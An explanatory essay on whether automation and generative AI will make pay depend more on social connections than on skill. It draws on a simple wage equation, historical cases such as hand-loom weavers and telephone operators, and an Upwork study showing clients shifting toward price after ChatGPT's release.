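# Will automation shift wages from rewarding skills toward rewarding social connections?

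## Three things a wage can reward: skills, social skills and connections

Automation is the use of machines for work that people used to do. Economists who study its effect on wages have mostly asked about the return to skill, which is how much more a worker earns for having more of a skill, other things equal. Machines can lower that return by taking over skilled tasks, or raise it by making skilled people more productive. Generative AI, software that writes text and code on request, has led some economists, bloggers and newspaper columnists to argue that when a machine can supply a skill cheaply, pay may come to depend more on whom a worker knows. The return to connections is how much more a worker earns, or how much likelier an employer is to hire that worker, because of whom the worker knows, other things equal.

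Saloi's blog post *Nepotism will be back* makes the argument most plainly. It starts from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. Once anyone can use a model to do the coding and thinking, Saloi argues, an employer will learn little from comparing candidates' abilities and will ask instead "who do I trust the most?" People have historically trusted family and close networks, so families would hire their own and use AI to cover the gaps in skill. Saloi imagines the Patel families who run motels across America running software companies instead, with every uncle and cousin a "founder". *The Great Displ-AI-cement* (2026), an opinion column in The Spectator Australia, reaches much the same conclusion, that when knowledge stops earning a premium, prospects will depend on "who you know, now more than ever".

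The World Economic Forum's *In the age of AI, are human connections the new hiring advantage?* (2026) reaches this conclusion from different premises. It argues that applicants today all use the same AI tools, so their applications look alike and recruiters go back to referrals, in which a current employee or business contact recommends a candidate. This argument does not depend on AI making people equally able. Candidates may differ as much as ever, but recruiters can't see the differences in their applications.

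The economist Tyler Cowen assumes that AI will widen the gap in ability between people, whereas Saloi assumes that AI will narrow it, but both expect connections to become more valuable. In an interview, Cowen said that a person's human network "could be 50x more valuable" (Perell, 2025, *Tyler Cowen*). He reasoned that the most productive people will have a free army of AI servants and so will be able to do vastly more than others, but will still need a human being to lend them money, fund them or hire them. The fiftyfold figure is a remark in conversation, with no calculation behind it.

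### Skill, social skill and connection

Three accountants illustrate the difference between skills, social skills and connections. The first has a skill, an ability to do a task well, and can close a company's monthly books in two days without an error. The second is ordinary at bookkeeping but has social skill, the ability to work with, understand and persuade people. This accountant can persuade a sales team that hates paperwork to file its receipts on time, and can tell from a client's hesitation that something is wrong, but moved to the city last month and knows nobody there. The third is average at both but has a connection, a personal tie to someone who can give them information, vouch for them, choose them or buy from them. In this case, the connection is a former flatmate who runs the finance department of a firm with a vacancy.

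A connection depends on a relationship, so if the flatmate quits, the accountant immediately loses the advantage, even though nothing about the accountant has changed. If all three accountants move abroad, the connected one loses most of their advantage, while the careful and persuasive ones keep most of theirs.

Economists have not always separated social skills from connections. In *An Economic Approach to Social Capital*, Glaeser, Laibson and Sacerdote define a person's social capital as the social characteristics that bring returns from dealing with others, including social skills, charisma and "the size of his Rolodex". They group these together because they consider them "practically indistinguishable". Their example is popularity, which may be inborn or the result of effort. This shows that talent is hard to distinguish from investment, but not that charm is hard to distinguish from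 a list of contacts. Their model also assumes that a person who moves away keeps only a fraction of the old social capital, which fits contacts much better than charm.

*A Typology of Social Capital and Associated Network Measures* (Jackson, 2017) splits social capital into seven kinds. Two of them cover most of the ways a connection helps a job-seeker. Information capital is access to useful information through other people, such as news of a vacancy that the firm has not yet advertised. Favour capital is the ability to call on people who help because they expect help in return. In Jackson's example, a woman draws on both to "produce" a job for herself. Favour capital differs from a skill in that she loses it if she asks too often without giving anything back, or if she neglects the friendship, whereas an accountant does not get worse at closing the books by doing it every month.

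The economist David Deming's finding that social skills have come to pay better in the United States concerns an ability. An employer who hired at random and then paid for performance would still reward an accountant for being persuasive, but not for having connections. The return to social skills can therefore rise whether the return to connections is rising, flat or falling.

Social skills and connections tend to go together, which makes their effects on pay harder to separate. Glaeser and colleagues found that people in occupations where social skills matter more also accumulate more social capital, measured by things such as membership of organisations. So if a survey finds that people who join organisations earn more, their higher pay may reflect their contacts, their social skills or both.

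Cowen's forecasts show how easy it is to confuse social skills with connections. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Top economist Tyler Cowen on the biggest problem of the AI age*, quotes a talk in which Cowen said "Charisma will matter more", which is a claim about social skills. Cowen also named immigrants and workers in the developing world among the likely winners, because they are willing to take the initiative and do something different. Many of them have few useful contacts in wealthy places. If the fiftyfold claim about networks is also right, charm and initiative will not be enough for some of them. In Sana's *AI will change everything, just not all at once*, Cowen expects lawyers to concentrate on winning and keeping clients, which again mixes social skills with connections. Winning a stranger's business takes social skill, while a client of twenty years is a connection.

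### A wage equation and three ways to change it

A simple equation keeps the claims separate:

log wage = a + r_s × skill + r_c × connections

Here r_s is the return to skill, r_c is the return to connections, and a sets the pay of a worker who has neither. Labour economists use the logarithm of the wage so that each return changes pay by a percentage rather than a fixed amount. If r_c is 0.10, a worker with one unit of connections earns about 10.5% more than an otherwise identical worker with none, because e^0.10 ≈ 1.105.

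In this example, skill and connections are each either 0 or 1, and a worker with neither earns $20 an hour. The starting values, r_s = 0.40 and r_c = 0.10, are invented. The table gives hourly pay at the start and after three different changes.

| | r_s | r_c | r_c ÷ r_s | Neither | Skill only | Connections only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.25 | $20.00 | $29.84 | $22.10 | $32.97 |
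| Connections pay more | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.50 | $20.00 | $29.84 | $24.43 | $36.44 |
| Skill pays less | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.50 | $20.00 | $24.43 | $22.10 | $27.00 |
| Both pay less, skill most of all | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 | $20.00 | $22.10 | $21.03 | $23.24 |

The relative return to connections, r_c divided by r_s, doubles in each change. In each case, a young accountant deciding between an evening course and an industry dinner would have more reason than before to choose the dinner, and a columnist could write that who you know now matters more.

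The three cases would affect workers very differently, however. When connections pay more, the well-connected accountant gets a raise of $2.33 an hour and the skilled one loses nothing. The worker with both advantages, who used to earn 65% more than the worker with neither, now earns 82% more. When only the return to skill falls, the connected accountant's pay does not change, the skilled accountant loses $5.41 an hour, and the gap between the worker with both advantages and the worker with neither shrinks to 35%. Cowen guesses in Sana that AI will cut the pay of consultants and law partners from $2 million a year to $350,000. That would mainly be a fall of this sort, though he also expects charm and initiative to earn more. When both returns fall, the connected accountant loses too, by about a dollar an hour, and the gap shrinks to 16%. Connections then pay less than before, even though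 their relative importance has doubled.

This last possibility deserves more attention than popular accounts give it because of what economists call commoditization, a change after which buyers treat workers of different skill as nearly interchangeable and choose mainly on price. Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, looked for it in contracts from Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers. They compared kinds of work by AI exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or greatly speed up. After the release of ChatGPT, clients hiring in the more exposed categories gave less weight to the information in a freelancer's profile and more to the hourly rate. According to UCLA Anderson Review's account of the study, clients now place less value on a great reputation.

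That is a difficulty for Saloi's argument. An employer who sees no difference between two candidates can hire a cousin, but can also hire whoever asks for less. Trust decides the choice only if the employer also cares about something that neither skill nor price settles, such as the risk that a stranger will steal the customer list. Saloi hints at this in saying that access and control become the new levers of power. But trust matters little on a freelance platform where the client buys a finished logo and never sees the designer again.

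The equation also has no term for skill multiplied by connections. Cowen's claim needs one, since Cowen thinks a network is worth most to the people who can do most with AI. The table assumes that a stays fixed, but automation could change it. If AI halves the return to skill by raising everyone else's pay, so that a rises by 0.20 as r_s falls from 0.40 to 0.20, the skilled accountant still earns $29.84 and the worker with neither advantage goes from $20 to $24.43. If AI instead lowers the labour share, the part of national income that goes to wages rather than to owners of capital, a could fall for everybody, whatever happens to the two returns.

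### What a connected worker earns, and who gets the job

Wage equations cover people who have jobs. Much of what connections do happens earlier, and studies often run the two outcomes together.

Suppose a job pays $30 an hour, and everyone who applies for it could earn $20 elsewhere. The extra $10 is called a rent, and it makes the job worth competing for. An applicant with a friend inside the firm has a 20% chance of getting the job, and a stranger has a 5% chance. The firm pays $30 to whomever it hires, so a researcher who compares wages inside the firm will conclude that connections add nothing. But before the firm chooses, the applicant with the friend can expect to earn $22.00 an hour on average, and the stranger $20.50. The $1.50 difference is the 15-percentage-point gap in their chances multiplied by the $10 rent. If the job paid only $20, the friend's help would not raise the applicant's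 expected pay.

The World Economic Forum cites an *Economic Times* report that young graduates in India have offered their first month's salary for a successful referral. The offer makes sense only if the job is better than their alternative, which for some may be no job at all. When job-seekers pay for referrals, the person who makes the introduction can receive part of the return to the connection.

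Saloi's argument is mostly about who gets the job. If AI makes the cousin and the stranger equally productive, the employer has a reason to hire the cousin but no obvious reason to pay the cousin more. Favouritism in the strict sense means choosing a connected person over a more productive one for personal gain. Hiring the cousin would not meet that definition, because no other candidate would be more productive.

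Family may also be the wrong tie to focus on. Fisher's *AI's opportunity paradox* cites the common estimate that about half of jobs and internships come through networks. It also describes the sociologist Mark Granovetter's 1970s research on 282 men, whose job leads tended to come from acquaintances rather than relatives or close friends. Acquaintances are a good source of what Jackson calls information capital because they hear news that a person's own circle does not. The kind of trust Saloi describes is closer to favour capital, and a change that raised the value of one might not raise the value of the other. The estimate that half of jobs come through networks also does not show what those jobs paid or how many people would have found similar work without the tip.

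An experiment by the economists Judd Kessler and Sara Heller comes closer to isolating an effect because it used random assignment. As Kessler recounts in Knowledge at Wharton, they took young people with summer jobs and gave a randomly chosen group a short letter of recommendation from their supervisor. The letters raised employment over the next year by 4.5% and earnings over four years by 4.9%. The rise in earnings does not by itself show that employers paid these workers a higher hourly wage, since a person who finds work sooner earns more at the same wage. The letter also drew on a connection, a supervisor willing to vouch for the worker, and gave employers accurate information about how the worker had performed.

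The hiring gap between people with and without connections can widen without helping anybody. A columnist in The Express Tribune (2026), a Pakistani newspaper, doubts that hiring was ever a meritocracy, and argues that connections were always the faster route to a job and that AI-written applications have now clogged the ordinary one. On this account, well-connected applicants are no better off than before, but the return to connections, which is the difference between the two groups' prospects, has risen because applicants without connections are worse off. Who has connections is not random either, because people tend to know others like themselves in class, education, ethnicity or occupation, a tendency called homophily.

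Screening, which is how employers judge applicants before hiring them, has stopped working well. It relies on signals. A signal is something an applicant shows, such as a degree or a tailored letter, that is informative because weaker applicants find it harder to produce. Kessler's example in Knowledge at Wharton is the cover letter, which used to take a strong and interested candidate hours and which anyone can now generate in minutes. In *LinkedIn CEO says that job seekers are sending out 30% more applications*, Burleigh (2026) reports chief executive Dan Shapero's view that as applications have risen since before the pandemic, it has become harder to know who can do the job. A worker's skill may be worth as much to the firm as ever, but r_s can still fall among new hires because employers cannot pay more for skill differences they cannot see.

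## How past automation changed what skills are paid

Power looms, dial telephones and office computers all did work that employers had paid skilled people to do, as generative AI does now. Economists who measured pay afterwards found that the return to skill fell in some occupations and rose in others, sometimes because of the same machine. Automation therefore does not always lower the pay for skill. Bookkeepers' pay, for example, rose.

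Economists mostly study automation by looking at tasks rather than whole jobs, because a machine usually takes over some of a job's tasks and leaves the rest to the worker. In 2003 David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane argued that computers replace people in routine tasks, which follow rules that a programmer can write down, such as adding up a ledger. They argued that computers also make people more productive in tasks whose rules nobody can fully write down, such as diagnosing a fault or persuading a customer.

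Automation can raise or lower pay. Workers lose some of their tasks to machines, but the work also gets cheaper, so customers may buy more of it and firms may need more people for the remaining tasks. New tasks can also appear, and according to MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?* they pay a premium because the expertise they need is scarce. Two equally automated occupations can fare differently, depending partly on whether machines took over the hard tasks or the easy ones.

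### Bookkeepers and inventory clerks

Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, compare two occupations that computers transformed after 1980. Bookkeepers and accounting clerks recorded transactions and reconciled bank statements. Stock and inventory clerks checked goods against specifications, kept inventories and computed prices. Much of the work in both jobs was routine, so a theory based only on how many tasks a computer could do would predict similar outcomes for both. The table gives average hourly pay, adjusted for inflation, and the number of workers in the United States.

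| | Pay, 1980 | Pay, 2018 | Change | Workers, 1980 | Workers, 2018 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeepers and accounting clerks | $13.07 | $18.17 | +39% | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | −32% |
| Stock and inventory clerks | $14.30 | $12.43 | −13% | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | +175% |

In 1980 the average inventory clerk earned $1.23 an hour more than the average bookkeeper. By 2018 the inventory clerk earned $5.74 less.

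Autor and Thompson assume that workers can do any task at or below their own level of expertise but none above it. They also assume that each worker must be able to do every task that remains in a job, because employers often can't split jobs up. Professionals, for example, file their own travel receipts because only they know what each expense was for. When computers took over inventory clerks' harder tasks, such as flagging items priced below the government support price, the clerks were left with counting, stocking and weighing, which almost anyone can do. More people could enter the job, and pay fell. In bookkeeping, computers took over the easier tasks and left the problem-solving, so fewer people qualified and those who did earned more.

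In MIT Sloan's *A new look at how automation changes the value of labor*, Neil Thompson gives taxi drivers as another example of commoditization, like the freelancers in Siddiq and Zhang's study. Knowing the streets used to set a good driver apart. Satellite navigation gave everyone that knowledge, which lowered pay and led to many more drivers.

To test the theory beyond a few examples, Autor and Thompson needed to measure expertise without deciding for themselves which tasks were hard. They used the language of job descriptions. People in a trade invent words for things that outsiders rarely discuss, so a rare word that turns up mostly in one field is a mark of expertise. An index built for teachers scores each word by how often it appears and how widely its uses spread across subjects:

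index = 10 × (log₁₀ U + 4)

Here U is the word's frequency, adjusted for that spread. "Color" scores 61.0 and "luminance" 30.5, which makes "luminance" roughly a thousand times rarer. Autor and Thompson reversed the scale so that a higher score meant more expertise, then averaged the scores over the words in each task and then over the tasks in each occupation. They did this for US government catalogues of job tasks from 1977 and 2018, and used software that compares the meaning of sentences to identify which tasks had disappeared and which were new. Proofreaders, for example, lost the simple task of laying proof and copy side by side on a reading board, which raised the job's average expertise. Dispatchers lost the expert task of rerouting telegraph and submarine cable circuits.

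Across 303 occupations, pay rose where the work came to require more expertise. A one-standard-deviation increase in expertise (measured across occupations in 1980) went with a wage rise of 17.5 log points, or about 19%. Actual changes in expertise were much smaller. An occupation whose expertise rose by a tenth of a standard deviation per decade would have ended the 38 years with pay about 7% higher than otherwise. Changes in expertise account for only about 4% of the differences in wage growth that remain after allowing for the broad type of occupation and the number of tasks, so the two clerks are far from typical.

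Another test makes it less likely that the pattern is a coincidence. Autor and Thompson took each occupation's task list from 1977 and calculated how its expertise would change if computers took over every routine task. Without using any later data, this calculation predicted which occupations would lose expertise and pay and which would gain both. The fall in the number of bookkeepers is harder to interpret. It fits with fewer people being qualified, but Autor and Thompson acknowledge that firms may have needed only so much bookkeeping.

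Autor and Thompson (2026) write in *Beyond Job Displacement* that the inventory job became "more accessible but less lucrative". Saloi's prediction that employers will hire family assumes that jobs will change much as the inventory clerk's did, with the machine doing the hard part. If they change as the bookkeeper's did, an unqualified cousin becomes a worse hire than before. The data are averages for whole occupations, so they cannot show whether bookkeepers with useful contacts were more likely to keep their jobs as a third of the jobs disappeared. The expertise measure also works worst for managers, who are among the workers whose contacts might be expected to matter. Their vague job descriptions score as inexpert although the jobs pay well.

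### Hand-loom weavers

The hand-loom weavers of early nineteenth-century Britain are the most famous losers from automation. Machines helped them at first by making yarn cheaper. Spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of work in the early 1700s and about 300 hours by 1795, according to Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*. Nearly all weaving was still done by hand at home, so cheap yarn increased demand for weavers, who enjoyed a golden age from about 1780 to 1800. Allen (2018), in *The hand-loom weaver and the power loom*, argues that their high earnings helped end this prosperity. Because weavers' labour was expensive, it became profitable to replace it with power looms even while the looms were still quite inefficient.

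Average weekly pay for hand-loom weavers then fell from 240 old pence in 1806 to 99 in 1820, while pay for factory workers in the cotton industry rose from 121 to 124. Weavers had earned twice as much as factory workers and ended up earning a fifth less. Prices did not fall to match, so weavers could buy much less food. A parliamentary committee calculated how much flour, oatmeal, potatoes or meat a weaver's weekly earnings would buy, and the average of the four fell from 281 lb around 1800 to 103 lb in the early 1820s. These figures are rough, since weavers were paid by the piece and those who testified were asking the government for help, but several independent sources show the same collapse.

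It is less clear whether the weavers lost a return to skill. Allen writes that the power loom "devalued the old skills". Acemoglu and Johnson describe weaving as easy to learn, with few barriers to entry, and note that many former spinners took it up. If they are right, much of what weavers earned in 1800 came from weavers being scarce, and r_s in the wage equation had less room to fall than the usual story suggests. Acemoglu and Johnson blame the power loom for the collapse in weavers' earnings, but in 1820 only about 11,000 people wove in factories. There were 240,000 hand-loom weavers that year, up 56,000 since 1806. The power loom became much faster than the hand loom, and much more common, during the 1820s. Crowding into an easy trade could therefore explain a good part of the fall before 1820.

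Acemoglu and Johnson also stress that workers had little power. Fewer than one British man in ten could vote, workers had no legal right to bargain together, and factory owners decided who could use the machines. Knowing an overseer may well have become more useful as work moved from cottages to factories. The wage series cannot test that guess, because it gives only one average for all weavers and no information about how they got work.

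### Telephone operators

Telephone switching allows a much better comparison, because automation reached different towns at different times. In 1920 telephone operator was one of the most common jobs for American women. Operators connected each call by plugging wires into a switchboard, and most were young, white and born in the United States. Over the next two decades AT&T, the dominant telephone company, replaced most local operators in over half of the network with equipment that let callers dial numbers directly. Lawrence, Massachusetts, got dial service in 1924, while Lowell, a similar town ten miles away, did not get it until 1939.

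Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, used these differences in timing to study 2,846 towns and cities with up to 100,000 people, 261 of which switched to dial before 1940. They compared successive groups of young women in census records before and after the switch. They also followed individual operators from one census to the next, using family-tree records to track women who changed their names when they married, and compared the operators with similar working women from the same neighbourhoods.

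The number of young operators fell by 50% to 80% as soon as a town switched to dial. Women who already had the job suffered most. Ten years later, they were 8 percentage points less likely to be operators than they would have been without the switch, and those who had been over 25 were about 7 points less likely to be working at all. The switch made women who were still working about 10 points more likely to have moved to a lower-paying occupation. In towns that kept their switchboards, operators later held jobs that typically paid about 8% more than those of their matched neighbours. The switch eliminated most of that advantage.

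Young women who reached working age after the switch to automatic dialing did better than experienced operators, and the share of them in work did not change measurably. They lost the operator jobs that had made up about 1.5% of young working women's employment, but the share in secretarial work rose by about half a percentage point and the share in restaurant work by about 0.8. Feigenbaum and Gross found no sign that wages fell, though their wage data are too thin to rule out a change of 10% either way. Newcomers could train for the jobs that were available, while experienced operators had skills that almost no other employer would pay for.

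Established operators may have lost more than skill. A woman with ten years at an exchange also had seniority and supervisors who knew her work, and the census recorded neither. Feigenbaum and Gross cite a 1933 US Women's Bureau survey of 78 displaced operators in two cities. A year later, the telephone company had taken back 18 of them and other industries employed 33. According to the Bureau's report, telephone companies had asked local businesses to help find work for the women, so some of them may have had a large local employer speaking up for them. The survey had no comparison group of operators without this help, so it gives no estimate of how much the help mattered.

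### Computers and the rising value of social skills

Computers reached far more occupations than the dial telephone did. From about 1980, routine work shrank across rich countries, mostly in clerical and production jobs in the middle of the pay scale. Employment grew in well-paid professional work and low-paid service work, a pattern economists call polarization. Autor, Levy and Murnane estimated that changes in the tasks people did could explain 60% of the shift in US demand towards college graduates between 1970 and 1998. Autor (2024), in *Automation, New Work, & Human Expertise*, points out that real wages of American workers without degrees fell after 1980 even though they became relatively scarcer. This is hard to explain unless employers' demand for them fell.

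In 2022, Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo estimated how much automation had changed US wages. They divided workers into about 500 groups by characteristics such as education, age and sex, and measured how much each group had specialised in routine work in industries that automated quickly. Falling relative wages among the groups that specialised in this work accounted for between 50% and 70% of the change in the US wage structure over four decades. Because the study compares groups, it doesn't show whether social connections affect pay among similar workers in the same group.

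Deming showed that the tasks computers left to workers increasingly involved other people. Between 1980 and 2012, jobs that require a lot of social interaction grew by nearly 12 percentage points as a share of the US workforce, while jobs that require a lot of mathematics but little social interaction shrank by 3.3 points. Pay and employment grew most strongly in jobs that require both. Deming argues that social skill raises a team's output because people who work well together can more easily divide tasks according to what each does best. Using two surveys that followed young Americans into work, one starting in 1979 and the other in 1997, Deming also found that the return to social skill was much greater in the 2000s than in the 1980s and 1990s.

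This is the best evidence that automation has gone along with higher pay for something other than technical ability. Some of that pay could have been for connections rather than social skill. For the older group, Deming's main measure of social skill combined how sociable people said they were with their membership of high-school clubs and sports teams, where people also make friends who may later hire them. For the comparison over time, Deming dropped clubs and sports and relied on answers about sociability and extraversion, which are closer to a pure trait. But extraverts also collect contacts, and the surveys did not measure those separately.

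### The return to cognitive skill after 2000

The wage reward for cognitive skill seems to have stopped growing around 2000. Paul Beaudry, David Green and Benjamin Sand argued in 2016 that US demand for cognitive tasks rose for decades and then declined, even though the supply of graduates kept growing. Graduates moved into jobs that less educated people used to do and pushed some of those people out of work. Gonzalo Castex and Evgenia Kogan Dechter, using the same pair of surveys as Deming, found that scores on an aptitude test had a 30% to 50% larger effect on wages in the 1980s than in the 2000s. The return to formal education rose over the same period.

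Castex and Dechter attribute the decline in the return to cognitive skill to slower technological progress in the 2000s. Beaudry, Green and Sand suggest that firms needed a lot of educated labour to build the new computer systems and less once they were in place. On either account, the return weakened as the wave of technology slowed, and not because clever machines had made clever workers less valuable, as people now fear AI will do.

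Autor and Thompson find that one standard deviation more expertise went with wages 16 log points higher in 1980 and 31 log points higher in 2018. Once they allow for the share of graduates in each occupation, the figures are 14 and 17, so most of the increase reflects the growing pay of graduates. This is compatible with the decline, because an aptitude score can lose value while degrees gain it. That would happen if employers increasingly used degrees to judge people whose ability they couldn't see, though none of these studies tests that explanation.

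Swedish military draft records provide a cleaner measure of the traits that gained value. Young men took cognitive tests, and a psychologist interviewed them to assess qualities such as persistence and emotional stability. Using these records, Per-Anders Edin and co-authors found that the return to these noncognitive skills rose steadily between 1992 and 2013, especially in the private sector and among the highest paid. Most of the men had not yet started a career when they were interviewed, so contacts made at work cannot have affected their scores. But a high score may have led to higher pay later partly through such contacts.

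### The nearest thing to a test of connections

A brief search found no study that measured the return to family ties or contacts before and after a wave of automation. The closest, *Computers as Stepping Stones?* (Arntz, Lipowski and colleagues, 2022), found that computers in West Germany reduced how much it helped to have educated parents.

Arntz and colleagues combined a long-running household survey with one that asked workers what tools they mainly used. The share mainly using computers or computer-controlled machines rose from 7% in 1986 to 38% in 1999 and then levelled off. Until the early 1990s, workers whose parents lacked the qualification that Germans need to enter university earned less than workers with the same level of schooling whose parents had it. The gap was about 5% among workers who held the qualification themselves and about 9% among those who did not. Both gaps roughly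 closed over the following years.

It could be a coincidence that the gaps closed as computers spread, since the 1990s brought many other changes to Germany. So Arntz and colleagues followed the same people in the same occupations and checked whether the gap closed faster where computers spread faster. They also predicted each occupation's computer use from its initial mix of tasks and the national trend, which reduces the risk that some change in the workforce was driving firms to computerise. Among workers qualified for university, the gap did close faster where computers spread faster. Pay rose more for those with less educated parents in occupations that took up computers, and such workers also became a larger share of these occupations. Among workers without the qualification, there was no clear effect.

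Parents' education is an imperfect measure of connections. Educated parents may know people who hire, but they may also pass on knowledge of a profession or teach their children how to behave in an interview. Arntz and colleagues list all of these as possible reasons for the original gap. A technology that made parents' knowledge outdated would close the gap even if their contacts stayed as useful as before.

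In the model that Arntz and colleagues use, a worker's output is αt + β, where α is the worker's own skill, t is the level of technology and β is the benefit of having educated parents. Suppose two workers both have a skill of 4, and β is 1 for one and 2 for the other. When t is 1, they produce 5 and 6, so the worker with less educated parents earns 83% as much as the other. When t doubles, they produce 9 and 10, and the figure rises to 90%. Having educated parents still adds the same amount to output, but skill now adds more. In the published version, Arntz, Lipowski and colleagues (2025) therefore describe the effect of technology as a rise in the return to skill relative to the return to parental background.

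If a technology instead halves what skill contributes, so that t falls from 1 to 0.5, the two workers produce 3 and 4, and the one with less educated parents earns 75% as much as the other. Arntz and colleagues note that technology that replaces workers' skills would reverse their prediction in this way, and they suspect that some deskilling explains why computers helped less qualified Germans little.

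## What generative AI has done to the pay for skill so far

The first studies of generative AI at work, which began to appear in 2023, suggested that it might be a deskilling technology of this kind. They compared workers with and without an AI assistant. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied customer-support agents, Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang studied professional writing, and other researchers studied programmers and management consultants. According to Siddiq and Zhang's summary of this work, AI raised the performance of less skilled workers more than that of highly skilled ones, so their output became more alike. In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) call this "expertise-leveling" and count it as one of five kinds of technological change, separate from automation. Computers took over the inventory clerk's hard tasks,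 whereas a support agent with an AI assistant still does the hard tasks but needs less skill to do them well.

Wong (2026), in *The Skill Content of AI*, describes an experiment in which Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave consultants at Boston Consulting Group access to GPT-4 and set them 18 tasks that it could handle and one chosen to be beyond it. AI helped a great deal with the 18. The last task required combining an executive interview with the company's internal data, and consultants who used AI were 19 percentage points less likely to get it right than those who worked without it. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and newer models may well manage that task. But wherever the limit of AI's abilities lies, telling good AI advice from bad is a skill that the AI does not supply.

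These early studies also tested assistants that people consulted while doing the work themselves. An AI agent, which carries out a whole task on its own, might have a different effect. In a theory by the economists Enrique Ide and Eduard Talamàs, AI that can't work alone raises the relative wages of less skilled workers by helping them solve hard problems. With agents, the best workers might pull ahead because they are better at choosing what to delegate and checking the results. The user-experience design blog UX Tigers speculates that the next generation of AI will return the advantage to the most talented. Autor and Thompson think that AI could make a few people's expertise more valuable and everyone else's less valuable, or could open exclusive occupations to more people. They expect some of both.

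None of this settles what happens to pay. If AI makes a weak support agent nearly as good as a strong one, the employer could pay the weak one more, pay the strong one less or keep the gain.

### Upwork before and after ChatGPT

Siddiq and Zhang studied what buyers did. In March 2026 they collected every searchable freelancer profile on Upwork, about 202,000, and kept the 49,610 freelancers who had listed a line of work and started at least one contract in 2022. These freelancers won 2.26 million contracts between January 2021 and March 2026. Siddiq and Zhang measured demand for each freelancer as the logarithm of one plus the number of contracts won in a quarter, because a few freelancers win a great many contracts and 52% of the quarterly counts are zero.

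They then divided what a client sees on a profile into four blocks: self-presentation (how freelancers describe themselves), credentials, reputation on the platform and price. The first three are signals of human capital, the economists' term for a worker's education, experience and skills. Software converted the text in each of these three blocks into a list of 384 numbers, giving similar numbers to texts with similar meanings, so Siddiq and Zhang did not have to decide in advance which degrees or phrases matter to clients. For each quarter, they fitted a regression that used the four blocks to predict how many contracts a freelancer would win. They made predictions only for freelancers they had left out when fitting it.

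Siddiq and Zhang measured how much each block contributed to a prediction using Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a total among several contributors. In an invented example with two blocks, the average freelancer's predicted demand is 0.65, and the prediction for one translator is 0.95 using reputation alone, 0.75 using price alone and 1.00 using both. Reputation adds 0.30 if it comes first and 0.25 if it comes after price, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.275. Price adds 0.10 if it comes first and 0.05 if it comes second, so its value is 0.075. The two values add up to 0.35, the difference between the translator's prediction and the average freelancer's. Siddiq and Zhang fitted a model for each of the 16 possible combinations of their four blocks.

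Finally, they compared how these values changed after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 in lines of work with different AI exposure:

value of block = b + ρ × exposure + λ × after + θ × (exposure × after)

"After" is 0 before the release and 1 from the last quarter of 2022 onwards. Exposure runs from 0 for audio production to 1 for translation. The term λ is the change that affected everyone, and θ is the extra change in the most exposed work. The table gives θ as a percentage of demand.

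| Block | What it contains | Since ChatGPT's release | April 2025 to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-presentation | Title, description, skill tags, country | −2.8% | −3.9% |
| Credentials | Education, past jobs, portfolio | −2.4% | −3.2% |
| Reputation | Past contracts, client feedback, ratings, badges | −2.9% | −3.5% |
| All three human capital blocks | | −7.8% | −10.1% |
| Price | Posted hourly rate | +1.1% | +1.8% |
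| Contracts won | | −7.0% | −9.6% |

The shift from human capital signals to price was largest in the last year of the data. UX Tigers predicts that better models will return the advantage to the strongest freelancers, but if that had already happened, the shift should have shrunk by then.

The 7.8% does not mean that clients now care 7.8% less about skill. The four values must add up to predicted demand, and clients gave the most exposed freelancers 7% fewer contracts relative to unexposed ones. The values therefore had to fall by about that much in total, as Siddiq and Zhang acknowledge. Profile text also reveals a person's occupation. Freelancers with the most similar self-descriptions were in the same broad category 57.5% of the time, compared with 18.6% for random pairs. If clients wanted fewer translators, the regression would associate profiles that read like a translator's with fewer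 contracts, and the human capital blocks would lose value even if clients chose among translators exactly as before. The rise in price's value is harder to explain this way because the total fell.

Siddiq and Zhang ran two further tests that come closer to measuring how clients choose between strong and weak freelancers. The first split freelancers into two halves by how much their profiles had helped them before ChatGPT. The stronger half's lead in contracts shrank by 6.2% more in the most exposed work than in unexposed work, and by 10.3% more in the last year. The second split freelancers by posted rate. Before ChatGPT, expensive freelancers won more contracts than cheap ones. Demand then moved towards cheap freelancers, the opposite of what would be expected if clients had started to treat a high price as a sign of quality. This shift was small at first (3.2%, which could be chance) and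 reached 7.9% in the last year.

Siddiq and Zhang also checked how often such results would arise by chance, by shuffling the exposure scores among the 102 lines of work 2,000 times and repeating the analysis. No shuffle produced falls in all three human capital blocks and a rise in price as large as the real ones. The comparison of strong and weak freelancers gave an effect at least as large as the real one in 35% of shuffles, and the comparison of expensive and cheap freelancers did so in 41%. In the last year of the data, these figures were 17% and 12%. Both effects appeared together in 4.4% of shuffles, and in 0.5% in the last year. The evidence that clients now see freelancers as interchangeable is therefore weaker than the evidence that something changed in exposed work.

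Siddiq and Zhang also saw each profile only as it stood in March 2026, although they could rebuild a freelancer's reputation quarter by quarter from past contracts. Their data leave out freelancers who had closed their accounts. The regressions predict who wins contracts but do not show that a degree or a good rating causes a client to hire. The exposure scores also look dated. They measure how much time a text model alone could save, so they rate graphic design at 0 and most software development at 0.05, on a scale where translation scores 0.8. Image generators and coding tools can now do a good deal of both kinds of work. If clients have begun to treat individual designers and programmers as interchangeable too, the comparison between more and less exposed work understates the change.

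### Clients turned to price

Saloi expected employers to fall back on trust. The Upwork data suggest that clients in the most exposed work instead gave more weight to price. The closest measure of trust in the data is a freelancer's reputation, which lost weight along with the rest of the profile. That result is the least certain of the three, since shuffled scores matched it 5.6% of the time, and 11% of the time in the last year, but there is no sign that reputation gained weight.

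A reputation on Upwork is not a personal connection, however, because any stranger can read a badge or a client's comment. Siddiq and Zhang had no data on personal ties and could not see which client hired whom, so they could not have detected whether AI led clients to go back to people they knew. Connections also probably matter less on Upwork than in most workplaces. The study is good evidence that cheaper skill can lead buyers to choose on price, but we can learn little from it about offices where managers and employees work together for years.

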